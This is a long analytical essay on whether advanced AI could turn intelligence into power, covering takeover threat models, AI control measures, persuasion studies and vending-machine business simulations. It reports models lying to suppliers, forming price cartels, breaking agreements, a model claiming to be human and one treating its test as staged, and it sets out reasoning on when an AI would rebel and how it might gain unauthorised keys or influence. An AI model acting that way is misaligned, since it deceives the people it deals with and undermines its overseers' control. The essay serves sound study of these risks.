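Figures that Anthropic published in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, give an idea of how much AI labour already exists. At any given time in August, about 30,000 AI agents, which are programs that work through a task in many steps with little supervision, were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*.

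A week has 168 hours, and a person with an ordinary job works 40 of them. An agent that never stops therefore works as many hours as 4.2 people, and 30,000 such agents work as many as 126,000 people. If each agent also works five times as fast as a person, together they do the work of 630,000 people.

The fivefold speed is an assumption, and it is lower than Amodei's 10 to 100 times. At twice human speed the total would be 252,000 workers, and at ten times it would be 1.26 million. A model writes much faster than anyone can type, but it spends some of its time waiting for programs to run or correcting its own mistakes.

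More importantly, the calculation counts hours of work but not what is achieved in them. Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. Even 630,000 workers who need this much direction are not a country of geniuses.

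More agents also make more work for their supervisors. An automatic monitor checks every action these agents take, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. Anthropic's systems flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further review, and about 50 of the most urgent cases reach a human.

### The part that cannot be hurried

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described a limit on what extra computing power can do. If a fraction *f* of a job cannot go any faster, and the rest goes *s* times faster, then:

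speed-up of the whole job = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

A drug project might take 50 weeks, with 40 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for cells to grow. If the thinking went five times faster, the project would take 8 + 10 = 18 weeks. If it went a hundred times faster, the project would take 10.4 weeks. Even instant thinking would leave the 10 weeks of waiting, so the project could finish at most five times faster. Extra workers run into the same limit, so the thinking time of 630,000 people would not make a drug company's projects finish 630,000 times faster.

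According to The Decoder's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude now writes most of the company's code, and the bottleneck is now the people who review it.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since tried to measure the overall effect by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff from August to October 2026. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Scripps News article *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Globaia, a website that summarised the findings, adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI.

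Outsiders cannot check this estimate. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

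Still, a doubling is a small effect for so much labour. One explanation is that AI research also needs experiments, which use scarce chips and take time to run. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a rough guess that researchers must work about five times faster for progress to double. Anthropic had suggested that a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it observed, or about 40-fold if it observed the fourfold gain in the post's title. The post is very sceptical of this figure.

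By Amdahl's formula, if work that is five times faster doubles progress, then *f* is 0.375 and progress could never be more than about 2.7 times faster. If doubling progress takes work that is 40 times faster, *f* is 0.49 and the limit is just over 2. These limits assume that researchers keep the same mix of thinking and experiments. In practice they would probably choose their experiments more carefully and so need fewer.

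Yudkowsky makes a similar point about superintelligence in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, where he suggests that people need so many experiments because they learn so little from each. He thinks a sufficiently intelligent mind watching a video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame. This may be right about physics, whose basic laws are few and simple. But biology contains a vast number of facts that could have been otherwise, such as which proteins a particular bacterium makes, and no mind could work these out from the laws of physics without observing the bacterium.

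How much fast thinking could speed up a takeover depends on the threat model. It could help a lot with breaking into computers, which is mostly thinking, but less with building factories, which requires waiting for concrete, machinery and permits, or with persuading officials, who take time to reply. However, people trying to stop an AI also have to wait for one another, and that delay helps the attacker if the attack consists mostly of thinking.

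### Problems too easy or too hard

Amdahl's limit concerns how soon a project can finish, but Hanania doubts that a more intelligent planner would succeed at all, because he thinks most problems are too easy or too hard for extra intelligence to matter. One of his hard problems is to make Xi Jinping resign, move to America and dream of playing cornerback for the Kansas City Chiefs. He puts the probability of success at zero for any planner.

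Hanania thinks taking over the world may be similar, because a planner would have to predict how people and institutions react to each other. Three people at a party form three pairs, six form 15, and a hundred form 4,950. Hanania describes such complexity as growing exponentially. The number of possible groups does grow that way, but the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of people. A program can master chess by playing against itself because the practice game is identical to the real one, but the world has no such practice version. A machine could build a model of the world, but it would have to test the model in a world it did not yet control.

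One reply is that an agent can get its way without predicting much. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, because it responds to each change as it happens. Politicians also rise by using opportunities they did not foresee. Hanania imagines a machine that bides its time and outwits whoever is in front of it. He answers that each step would be harder than the last, and that the delay would give people time to adjust and to build rival AIs. A machine that understood this might settle for making its company more efficient.

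He may be right, but only if the obstacles grow faster than the machine's resources. The opposite happened to the East India Company, which used the taxes it collected after Plassey to pay for the soldiers who won its next wars. Problems can also become easier. With antibiotics, an ordinary doctor today can often cure a serious blood infection that the best doctor in the world could not have cured in 1900. A machine that did good research might make other problems easier in the same way, though only as fast as the research could go.

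Amodei accepts that intelligence has diminishing returns. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that economists should think about the marginal productivity of intelligence, as they do for land and labour. In biology, he said, you eventually have to try things and get medicines past regulators, and he doubts that a godlike machine would be much better at this than 100 million geniuses. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he predicted that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

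AI could therefore be very dangerous even if the returns to intelligence diminish. Amodei expects them to start diminishing somewhere above the level of a human genius, which would still allow his "country of geniuses". A sceptic who finds diminishing returns reassuring has to argue that they set in at about the level of the cleverest people alive. The flat part of the Swedish earnings curve suggests this for income, but the Finnish curve suggests the opposite.

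### Headroom

Grace considers how much *headroom* each task has, meaning how far performance could rise above the best human level. She points out that some tasks have almost none. A careful child never loses at noughts and crosses, so no player can do better. Forks are perhaps 95 per cent as good as they can be, so a superhuman designer could improve them only a little.

Greater intelligence may also bring little improvement on some difficult tasks. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If the errors doubled every two days, measuring today's weather ten times more accurately would extend a useful forecast by less than a week, and a hundred times more accurately by less than two weeks. Better measurement helps even less in the real atmosphere, because errors at the smallest scales grow fastest. If human affairs behave like this,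 a superintelligence would predict events only a little further ahead than a good analyst.

Grace expects plenty of room to improve on human performance where thinking time is the bottleneck or where people use clumsy methods. Long multiplication was an example before calculators, since people can hold only a few digits in their heads. She guesses there is a lot of room overall, but does not think this is obvious.

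There is a limit to how good a fork can be, but success in a lawsuit or a war depends on being better than the opponent, so further improvement is always worth having as long as the other side keeps competing. Grace adds that the benefits may cancel out. If both sides hire superhuman lawyers, trials may end much as they do now. A machine that beat people at such contests could win only what they had to lose, but that includes control over people, so this limit does not help a sceptic much.

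However, greater intelligence is an advantage in a contest only if there is also room to play better than people already do. A superintelligence could not beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that draughts ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and the best human players had already come close to playing without mistakes. In chess, even the world champion makes mistakes that a program can exploit. Nobody knows whether diplomacy and war are more like draughts or chess, though the record of human blunders in both suggests there is room for improvement.

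### People with the same tools

People facing a superhuman machine might have tools to help them. Grace calls human-level capability a moving target because people keep getting better tools. An AI agent that made art would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022.

Grace lists three advantages that an agent might still have over a person with AI tools. Some abilities may have no tool version, if training always produces an agent. An agent can keep the final goal in mind throughout the work, while a tool handles only its own part. An agent can also use its abilities more smoothly, as someone good at mental arithmetic does sums that others would not bother to get out a calculator for. But for a large decision, such as buying a house, everybody gets out the calculator. Grace concludes that agents would have the greatest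 advantage in fast-moving situations, and perhaps little in large, slow projects such as advanced science.

Chess gives some evidence about how long people can add something to the machines they work with. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against opponents who included grandmasters with their own computers. They won largely because they were good at deciding when to trust which program. As programs improved, human partners had less to add, and today a person who overrules the best programs will usually make the move worse. Chess players with programs kept up with programs alone for only a few years, though people with tools may keep up for decades in some other fields.

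*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. Like Henrich, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute human power to shared knowledge and tools, and they argue that we are already superintelligent by the standards of our distant ancestors. They conclude that biology does not fix human ability and that AI is one more tool that raises it.

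Narayanan and Kapoor expect some tasks to leave little room for improving on human performance. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams of them with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They make an exception for tasks where speed matters. They call AI a normal technology, as they do electricity and the internet, and expect it to have substantial effects, but they think organisations will take decades to adapt to it.

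Narayanan and Kapoor therefore advise governments and companies to stop capability from turning into power, rather than try to stop AI from becoming more capable. Governments and companies can give each system only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, and install automatic cut-offs like the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that an untrustworthy system would get control of anything important, because it would first have to perform reliably in less important jobs.

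This is a better argument than the remark about physicists, because it explains why a very capable machine might remain weak and gives people something to do about it. One weakness appears in Karnofsky's comparison of AI systems with a population planning a revolution. Such people mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail, and behave well until they see a real chance of success. If a machine reasoned the same way, a good record in minor jobs would be poor evidence of how it would behave in a major one.

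Controls also slow work down, because a supervisor who has to approve every action limits how fast it can go. A company that removes the supervisor will finish sooner than its competitors, so the people who set up such controls may come under pressure to loosen them just when the systems become capable enough to need them. Narayanan and Kapoor can correctly answer that companies also lose money when badly controlled systems fail, but that incentive protects the public only against failures that hurt the company.

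### How easy takeover would have to be

Whether a lead in AI would give a decisive strategic advantage depends partly on how fast the technology is moving. Suppose two companies improve at the same rate and one is six months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. An acceleration like the one METR reported makes the same lead a bigger advantage, since six months of progress at double speed equals a year of progress at the old speed.

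Even a large lead may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, yet the Soviet Union kept control of eastern Europe. America had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and its government did not want another war. A lead in capability is decisive only if its owner can turn it into enough weapons, money or followers before others catch up, and is willing to use them.

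The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who takes the danger from AI seriously, has examined how much the usual argument depends on takeover being easy. In his account, an AI deciding whether to try would consider how much it wants what it could do with the world, how likely the attempt is to succeed, how bad failure would be, how much it objects to the steps along the way, and how good its situation would be if it simply cooperated. If *W* is the value it places on success, *F* on failure and *B* on cooperating, and it has no objection to the methods, then in the simplest version it should try only if its chance of success is greater than:

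(*B* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*)

Suppose that success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and cooperation 90. It should then rebel only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If cooperation is worth only 20, a chance above 20 per cent is enough. If the AI loses little by failing, so that failure is worth 80 and cooperation is again worth 90, the threshold is 50 per cent. People could make rebellion less attractive by treating cooperative systems well, or by making it more likely that they would catch and stop a rebellious one.

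If an AI dislikes lying or killing so much that taking over by those means is worth only 85 to it instead of 100, it should cooperate even if it is certain to win. But if it has many easy ways to take over, it may find one that avoids whatever it dislikes, and then success is worth the full 100.

Carlsmith thinks that the classic arguments, such as those of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, assume an AI that could take over the world in many different ways and would almost certainly succeed. For such an AI, other considerations hardly matter, and even a slight preference for a world under its control is enough reason to act. Bostrom imagines an AI with the harmless task of making at least one paperclip, which takes over the world so that it can check again and again that it has made one. This makes sense only if taking over the world has almost no downside for the AI.

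The objection that smart people do not rule the world is most useful against the assumption that a superintelligence would almost certainly succeed if it tried to take power. A sceptic can weaken this assumption without proving that a superintelligence would be powerless. If the sceptic's reasons lower its chance of success to, say, 60 per cent, then what it does will depend on its exact goals, its scruples and how it expects people to treat it.

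Defenders can reply that weaker systems are only a stage on the way to ones that could take over easily. Carlsmith grants that this may be true, but thinks the earlier stage matters a great deal, because systems that cannot yet take over could help people with safety research and computer security before more powerful ones arrive. He also assumes that an AI would judge its own chances fairly well. De Soto judged his badly, and his expedition killed thousands of people in the American southeast even though he conquered nothing.

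## Experiments on whether AI ability carries over to influence and business

Amodei assumes that his country of geniuses would excel at statecraft, while Patel doubts that training on work such as coding gives a system much skill at gaining power. Researchers can't test statecraft directly, but since 2025 they have tested some of the skills it involves by having AI systems try to change people's minds, run shops, bargain and bet on news events. If Patel is right, a system's results on these tests should have little to do with its results on academic ones.

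### Changing people's minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of persuasion. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran four experiments with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for the proposal, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

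People who talked to an AI moved about 13 points further towards the proposal than the control group did. Ordinary members of the public moved their partners by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the winners of an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 7.2. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved their partners by 8.3 points. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

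Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, and could look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, though the improvement could be due to chance, and the AI was still about four points ahead.

The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers held it to roughly their length and speed. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true. In Bostrom's terms, the AI's advantage looks more like one of speed than of quality.

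An AI that matches world-class debaters at their pace is still remarkable, and it doesn't have to keep to that pace in a text chat. Speech might hold it to a human pace, because listeners can take in only so many words a minute, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text.

The fourth experiment used 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After a chat with a canvasser or an AI, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group's, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence, more than three times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would do no better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This result is only weak evidence against their prediction, because giving away a few pence is hardly against anyone's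 interests.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

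A lasting shift of two points would still interest a political campaign, because an AI can hold so many conversations at once. A million 14-minute chats would take about 233,000 hours, which 30,000 agents could complete in eight hours. Getting a million voters to take part would be harder. At the roughly £12 an hour the researchers paid, the voters would cost £2.8 million, which a large campaign could afford. But people who join paid surveys are more willing than most to sit through a long political argument with a stranger.

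Power also depends on whom one can persuade. Szilard needed to change the mind of James Byrnes, who had advisers, political interests and firm views of his own, rather than shift the opinions of a thousand strangers by a few points. Nobody has run an experiment on whether an AI could have done better with Byrnes, and it would be hard to design one.

### Running a shop

Backlund and Petersson (2025) designed the first of the business tests, *Vending-Bench*, because of the gap between academic and practical ability. They observed that language models had reached PhD level in many academic fields but had not become the digital co-workers one might have expected, and they suspected that models had trouble staying on course over long periods. Their test therefore put a model in charge of a simulated vending machine, a job made up of a great many easy steps. The models often got worse over long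 runs.

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by giving them businesses to run, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the instructions, under which Claude was the owner, had to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claude could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on the office messaging system.

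The model, nicknamed Claudius, was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, but it lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. It also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an account of the second phase, reports that by December 2025 newer models and better tools had made the shop profitable, with few weeks at a loss, and that it had branches in New York and London. Anthropic kept changing the set-up throughout, for example by giving Claudius customer-tracking software, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from a cleverer model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop still had trouble with legal problems and manipulation by customers.

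Customers outside Anthropic treated the agents no better. That same month, journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tried a version in which one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agents started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

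These are small businesses with odd customers. By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven real machines, all in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with a little over $14,000 in total sales. Anthropic's employees had a stake in the experiment and also enjoyed playing tricks on Claudius. Its mistakes are still informative, because they came from being too eager to please people who wanted something from it, not from a lack of knowledge or arithmetic. Anyone who hopes to keep money or power has to deal with such people regularly.

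Simulations make it easier to compare models, because each one faces the same conditions. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email, stocks the machine and pays a fee of $2 a day. Some suppliers overcharge or swap the goods, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over five or six runs:

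| Model family | Average final balance, in order of release |
|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5.5 $7,524; GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619; GPT-6 Astra $15,515; GPT-6 Sol $14,428 |
| Grok | Grok 4.3 $35; Grok 4.5 $3,887; Grok 4.6 $9,047; Grok 4.7 $10,537 |
| Claude Opus | Opus 4.6 $8,018; Opus 4.7 $10,937; Opus 5 $11,182; Opus 5.5 $9,235 |

The best score has risen by about $820 a month. Astra's year of trading cost $810 in model usage fees and earned about eighteen times that. This matters for Karnofsky's scenario, in which AI systems earn money and use it to rent more computers, although the customers and money here were imaginary.

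There is no human baseline for these scores. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, which would mean Astra made a quarter of what a skilled person could. But Andon Labs built the simulation, and someone who did not know how it worked might do much worse.

*AutoVend* (2026) is a harder version in which one agent runs 20 vending machines in factories, offices, blocks of flats and on a campus, with a shared warehouse and a charge for every restocking visit. It also uses a tougher baseline, a simple program that orders and restocks by fixed rules. Four of the five AI agents did worse than this program. Shops have used such rules for decades, and a clever manager would adopt them and use the time saved for other work.

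### Bargaining and keeping promises

Much of the money in Vending-Bench 2 comes from bargaining with suppliers, and some models lie when they bargain. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda. It told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for but not received, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as an old distributor's price list. Both examples come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had reasoned its way to a made-up one.

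Andon Labs also has models compete at the same location, where they can email each other. In a July 2026 contest between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the models began to coordinate their prices once they learned they would be rivals. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, and the other two models broke a combined three. An earlier Claude model, Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices.

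That plan is a small example of an agent seeking power because it would help it make money, although nobody had asked it to dominate anyone. It also shows more skill at reading a situation than Claudius had a year earlier. But treachery has few consequences in the simulation. The game ends after a year, no court enforces the agreements, and a cheated partner cannot warn the rest of the trade. Cortés needed his allies to return to him after a terrible defeat, and they probably would not have done so if he had already broken 11 promises to them.

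Models can do well without lying. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, and Andon Labs never caught it in a lie.

Other studies have tested bargaining alone. In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with each other more than 100,000 times. Warm agents did well on every measure, and dominant ones were especially good at getting a large share of whatever was at stake. Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, also in 2025, had different models act for buyers and sellers. Some models consistently got better prices than others, and some overspent their budgets or accepted unreasonable deals. Both studies used models that are now old and had agents bargain with other agents. People may be harder to bargain with, because they can walk away, take offence or call a competitor.

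### Forecasts, bets and trades

On 5 September 2026 an AI won one of the seasonal Metaculus Cups for the first time. Hundreds of people and programs forecast news events in these contests, which are held on the website Metaculus. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth.

In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the competing companies calls such wins "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. He attributes the machines' success mainly to how much they can read, an advantage the debaters also faced. An AI does in half an hour research that would take him a week, and for one question an AI forecaster read through Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

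Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions as teams. The score is the bots' average lead per question, so a negative number means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. The professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone individually.

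Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people would keep up with AI at forecasting still holds, but only just, and the bots have closed nearly all of a large gap in about a year. If the bots level off here, that will be good evidence that forecasting leaves little room to do better than people, whereas pulling ahead by 2028 will be good evidence against that view.

An accurate forecast gives nobody power until someone acts on it, and the simplest way to act on it is to bet. FutureSearch, the company whose AI came fifth, had made 6 per cent since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. A developer of Preseen, another entrant, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. That return is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because among so many gamblers someone will have an extraordinary run by luck. The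 6 per cent is a better guide to what forecasting skill earns, though three months is a short time to judge by.

The best-known live trading contest between models shows the same problem more clearly. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrencies for about two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 per cent and DeepSeek's model about 5 per cent. The other four lost roughly 30 to 60 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5 came last, although it was among the strongest models on academic tests.

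Two weeks of trading results provide almost no evidence of skill, so the contest mostly recorded which models took large risks in a falling market. An excellent trader might have an expected yearly gain as large as the typical swing in a year's results. Over two weeks, that trader's expected gain would be only about a fifth of the typical swing, because expected gains grow in proportion to time, while swings grow in proportion to its square root. The trader would therefore lose money in about two out of every five two-week periods.

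### Whether the scores rise together

Academic and practical scores have risen together across generations of models. Grok's result on Vending-Bench 2 rose from $35 to $10,537 in a few versions, while models in general also got much better at mathematics and coding. But almost everything about language models improves with time, and developers may have worked on both kinds of skill, so this does not show that skill at coding produces skill at business.

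Comparisons between models from the same period are more telling. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out within days of each other in September 2026. Fable scored 65.0 per cent and Astra 57.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of difficult academic questions, and they were almost level on an independent index of coding ability, at 67.2 and 67.0, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*. On Vending-Bench 2, Astra made $15,515 and Fable $5,422. Two months later, Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, but it came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2.

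This is roughly what Patel would expect, since the model with the highest academic scores got unremarkable results running a shop. But a few pairs of models cannot establish much, and the leading models' academic scores are so close together that this is another case of restricted range. The link between academic scores and business results may be strong over the whole span from Claudius to Astra.

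Fable 5.2's score may also not reflect its ability. It had apparently read the paper that introduced the test, and it spent the simulated year suspecting that everything was staged, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. Its suspicions were partly correct, since the published rules mention dishonest suppliers and sudden demands for refunds. A model might trade more boldly if it thought the money was real, or it might be just as suspicious in a real shop.

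Some of the variation comes more from what might be called a model's character than from its competence. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved much better than earlier Claude models and earned less. Opus 5.5 considered joining a cartel about thirty times and always decided against it, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined one in all six of its contests. Opus 5.5 earned about $1,900 less than Opus 5, though a gap of that size could be due to chance.

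Unlike the shopkeeping experiments, the persuasion experiments suggest that some social influence, at least in writing, comes with knowledge and speed. The AI's ability to assemble facts quickly, which is close to what academic tests reward, mattered more than the debaters' training or the canvassers' experience. Participants even rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

Patel's claim therefore holds up fairly well for the skills a shopkeeper needs and less well for written persuasion. But it concerns only what AI systems gain from practising coding, and developers can also train them directly to run a business, sell and negotiate. These skills are economically valuable too, so companies have the same commercial reason to train for them. If they do, practical ability could keep rising quickly even if coding contributes nothing to it.

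Patel also argues that power comes mostly from authority and trust, a claim these experiments barely test. Each persuader had one short conversation with a stranger. The experimenters gave each simulated shopkeeper its job, bank account and right to trade on the first day, and no shopkeeper had to persuade anyone to let it keep them.

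## Power that people hand to AI systems and power that systems take

Most power outside those tests is also granted by other people. A bank honours a billionaire's signature, for example, but could in principle refuse. This is the best reason to doubt that a machine could gain control through intelligence alone, since nobody has to obey a machine just because it is clever.

### Keys and locks

In *Intelligence as privilege escalation*, Cole Wyeth calls this "keyholder" power. He suggests that people collect power by filling the world with locks to which they are the key. A rich woman can buy a factory because her bank responds to her password, her face and her identity documents.

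Keys of this kind are usually arbitrary. Nobody can deduce a random password, or become the eldest child of a king, by reasoning well. Wyeth gives the example of Aragorn in *The Lord of the Rings*, who has many skills but gets the throne because he is the heir, while the wizard Gandalf could not have it. Keyholder power therefore explains why physicists do not run the world, even if greater intelligence is always useful. Wyeth adds that voters often have good reason to avoid a brilliant schemer, because they can more easily check that a predictable person with firm principles will serve their interests.

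Wyeth treats intelligence as the ability to gain access that nobody meant to give. Security engineers call this *privilege escalation*, as when someone with an ordinary account gains an administrator's rights. Wyeth compares an intelligent agent to a wizard or a hacker, who understands the rules well enough to exploit them.

He suggests that in most situations power grows roughly in proportion to the power someone already has, and he does not think that intelligence determines how fast it grows. An investor who starts with $1 million and earns 20 per cent a year would need about 52 years to overtake one who starts with $1 billion and earns 5 per cent. A clever newcomer who follows the rules may not catch up within a lifetime, so the danger from a clever machine depends largely on whether it could jump ahead.

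Wyeth suspects that a superintelligence far ahead of everyone else could take power without being given it, perhaps by inventing a powerful new technology. But he isn't sure that any individual has gained power so drastically and quickly since people began to allocate resources by privilege. Pizarro may come closest, since he gained the use of the Inca emperor's authority by capturing him, but even he had a king's licence and needed years of fighting afterwards.

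When humans came to dominate chimpanzees, there were no bank accounts or offices to get into. Wyeth thinks escalation may become harder as people put more of the world behind locks. But many modern locks are digital, and a machine can reach them from anywhere. A password also works for anyone who types it, whereas a palace guard might recognize an impostor.

Wyeth suspects that personal experience distorts the judgement of both sides. World leaders know how much depends on holding the right keys, and they have seldom seen anyone get far without them, which may be why warnings about superintelligence do not persuade them. Many of those who give the warnings are self-taught outsiders, who may overrate what grit and genius can do.

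### Working without wages

A clever person who starts with nothing can save money. Robert Clive went to India as a clerk and came home with a fortune. Grace expects that AI systems will usually receive no wages, so a program that did the same clerical work would probably have nothing to save. Companies pay people partly to motivate them, but a system does the work it was trained for without pay. People would also own and run the systems, so the proceeds would go to the owners.

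Grace mentions that a system that writes advertisements might get around this by wording them to sell the product and also slightly further some aim of its own, which would gain it a little influence that nobody granted. Otherwise, a system without property, legal rights or a vote has few ways to build up power through ordinary work. It would be worse off than a poor but talented immigrant, who can sign a lease, sue an employer and eventually stand for office.

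Employers also have reason to distrust AI systems. Grace points out that a system whose aims differ slightly from its employer's will do a slightly worse job. Even a system with exactly the right aims is worth less to an employer who cannot verify them, so the employer should prefer a person with good software who performs equally well. She regards this distrust as one more force against AI systems, but thinks a large enough advantage in performance could outweigh it.

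A machine could get past some of these barriers without any change in the law. A company can own land and make contracts, and if its director approves whatever an AI adviser recommends, the adviser controls the company's property in practice without owning it. Cryptocurrency is an even simpler case, because the network checks only for the right key and cannot detect whether a person is using it.

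People might also remove the barriers on purpose. Grace imagines AI systems that have no property and no say in decisions, but speak so well that people are always at risk of handing them power. The systems might movingly claim to be an oppressed minority who suffer. In the persuasion experiments, AI changed opinions more than champion debaters did, though most of the effect wore off within months. A plea for legal rights would need support that lasted long enough to pass a law, but the systems, unlike the persuaders in the experiments, could repeat the plea every day.

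### What people have already handed over

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of people delegating work to AI. Raj reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic rated each kind of work on a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works with no human involved. Leading a task is level 4. At level 3 Claude does large parts of a task under close direction, and more than 90 per cent of the work was at that level or above.

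None of it was at level 5, where a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then build, test and deploy a solution by itself. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based its estimates on internal records such as Slack messages.

Anthropic used its own models to rate its own work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the risks of this and the lack of a standard method. A model might misjudge how much of a task another copy of itself had done, or repeat an employee's exaggeration. It is hard to say whether such errors raised or lowered the figures, but the ratings would have to be very wrong to turn a small change into a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months.

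METR's investigation of the company gives some independent support. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Other evidence is scarce. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

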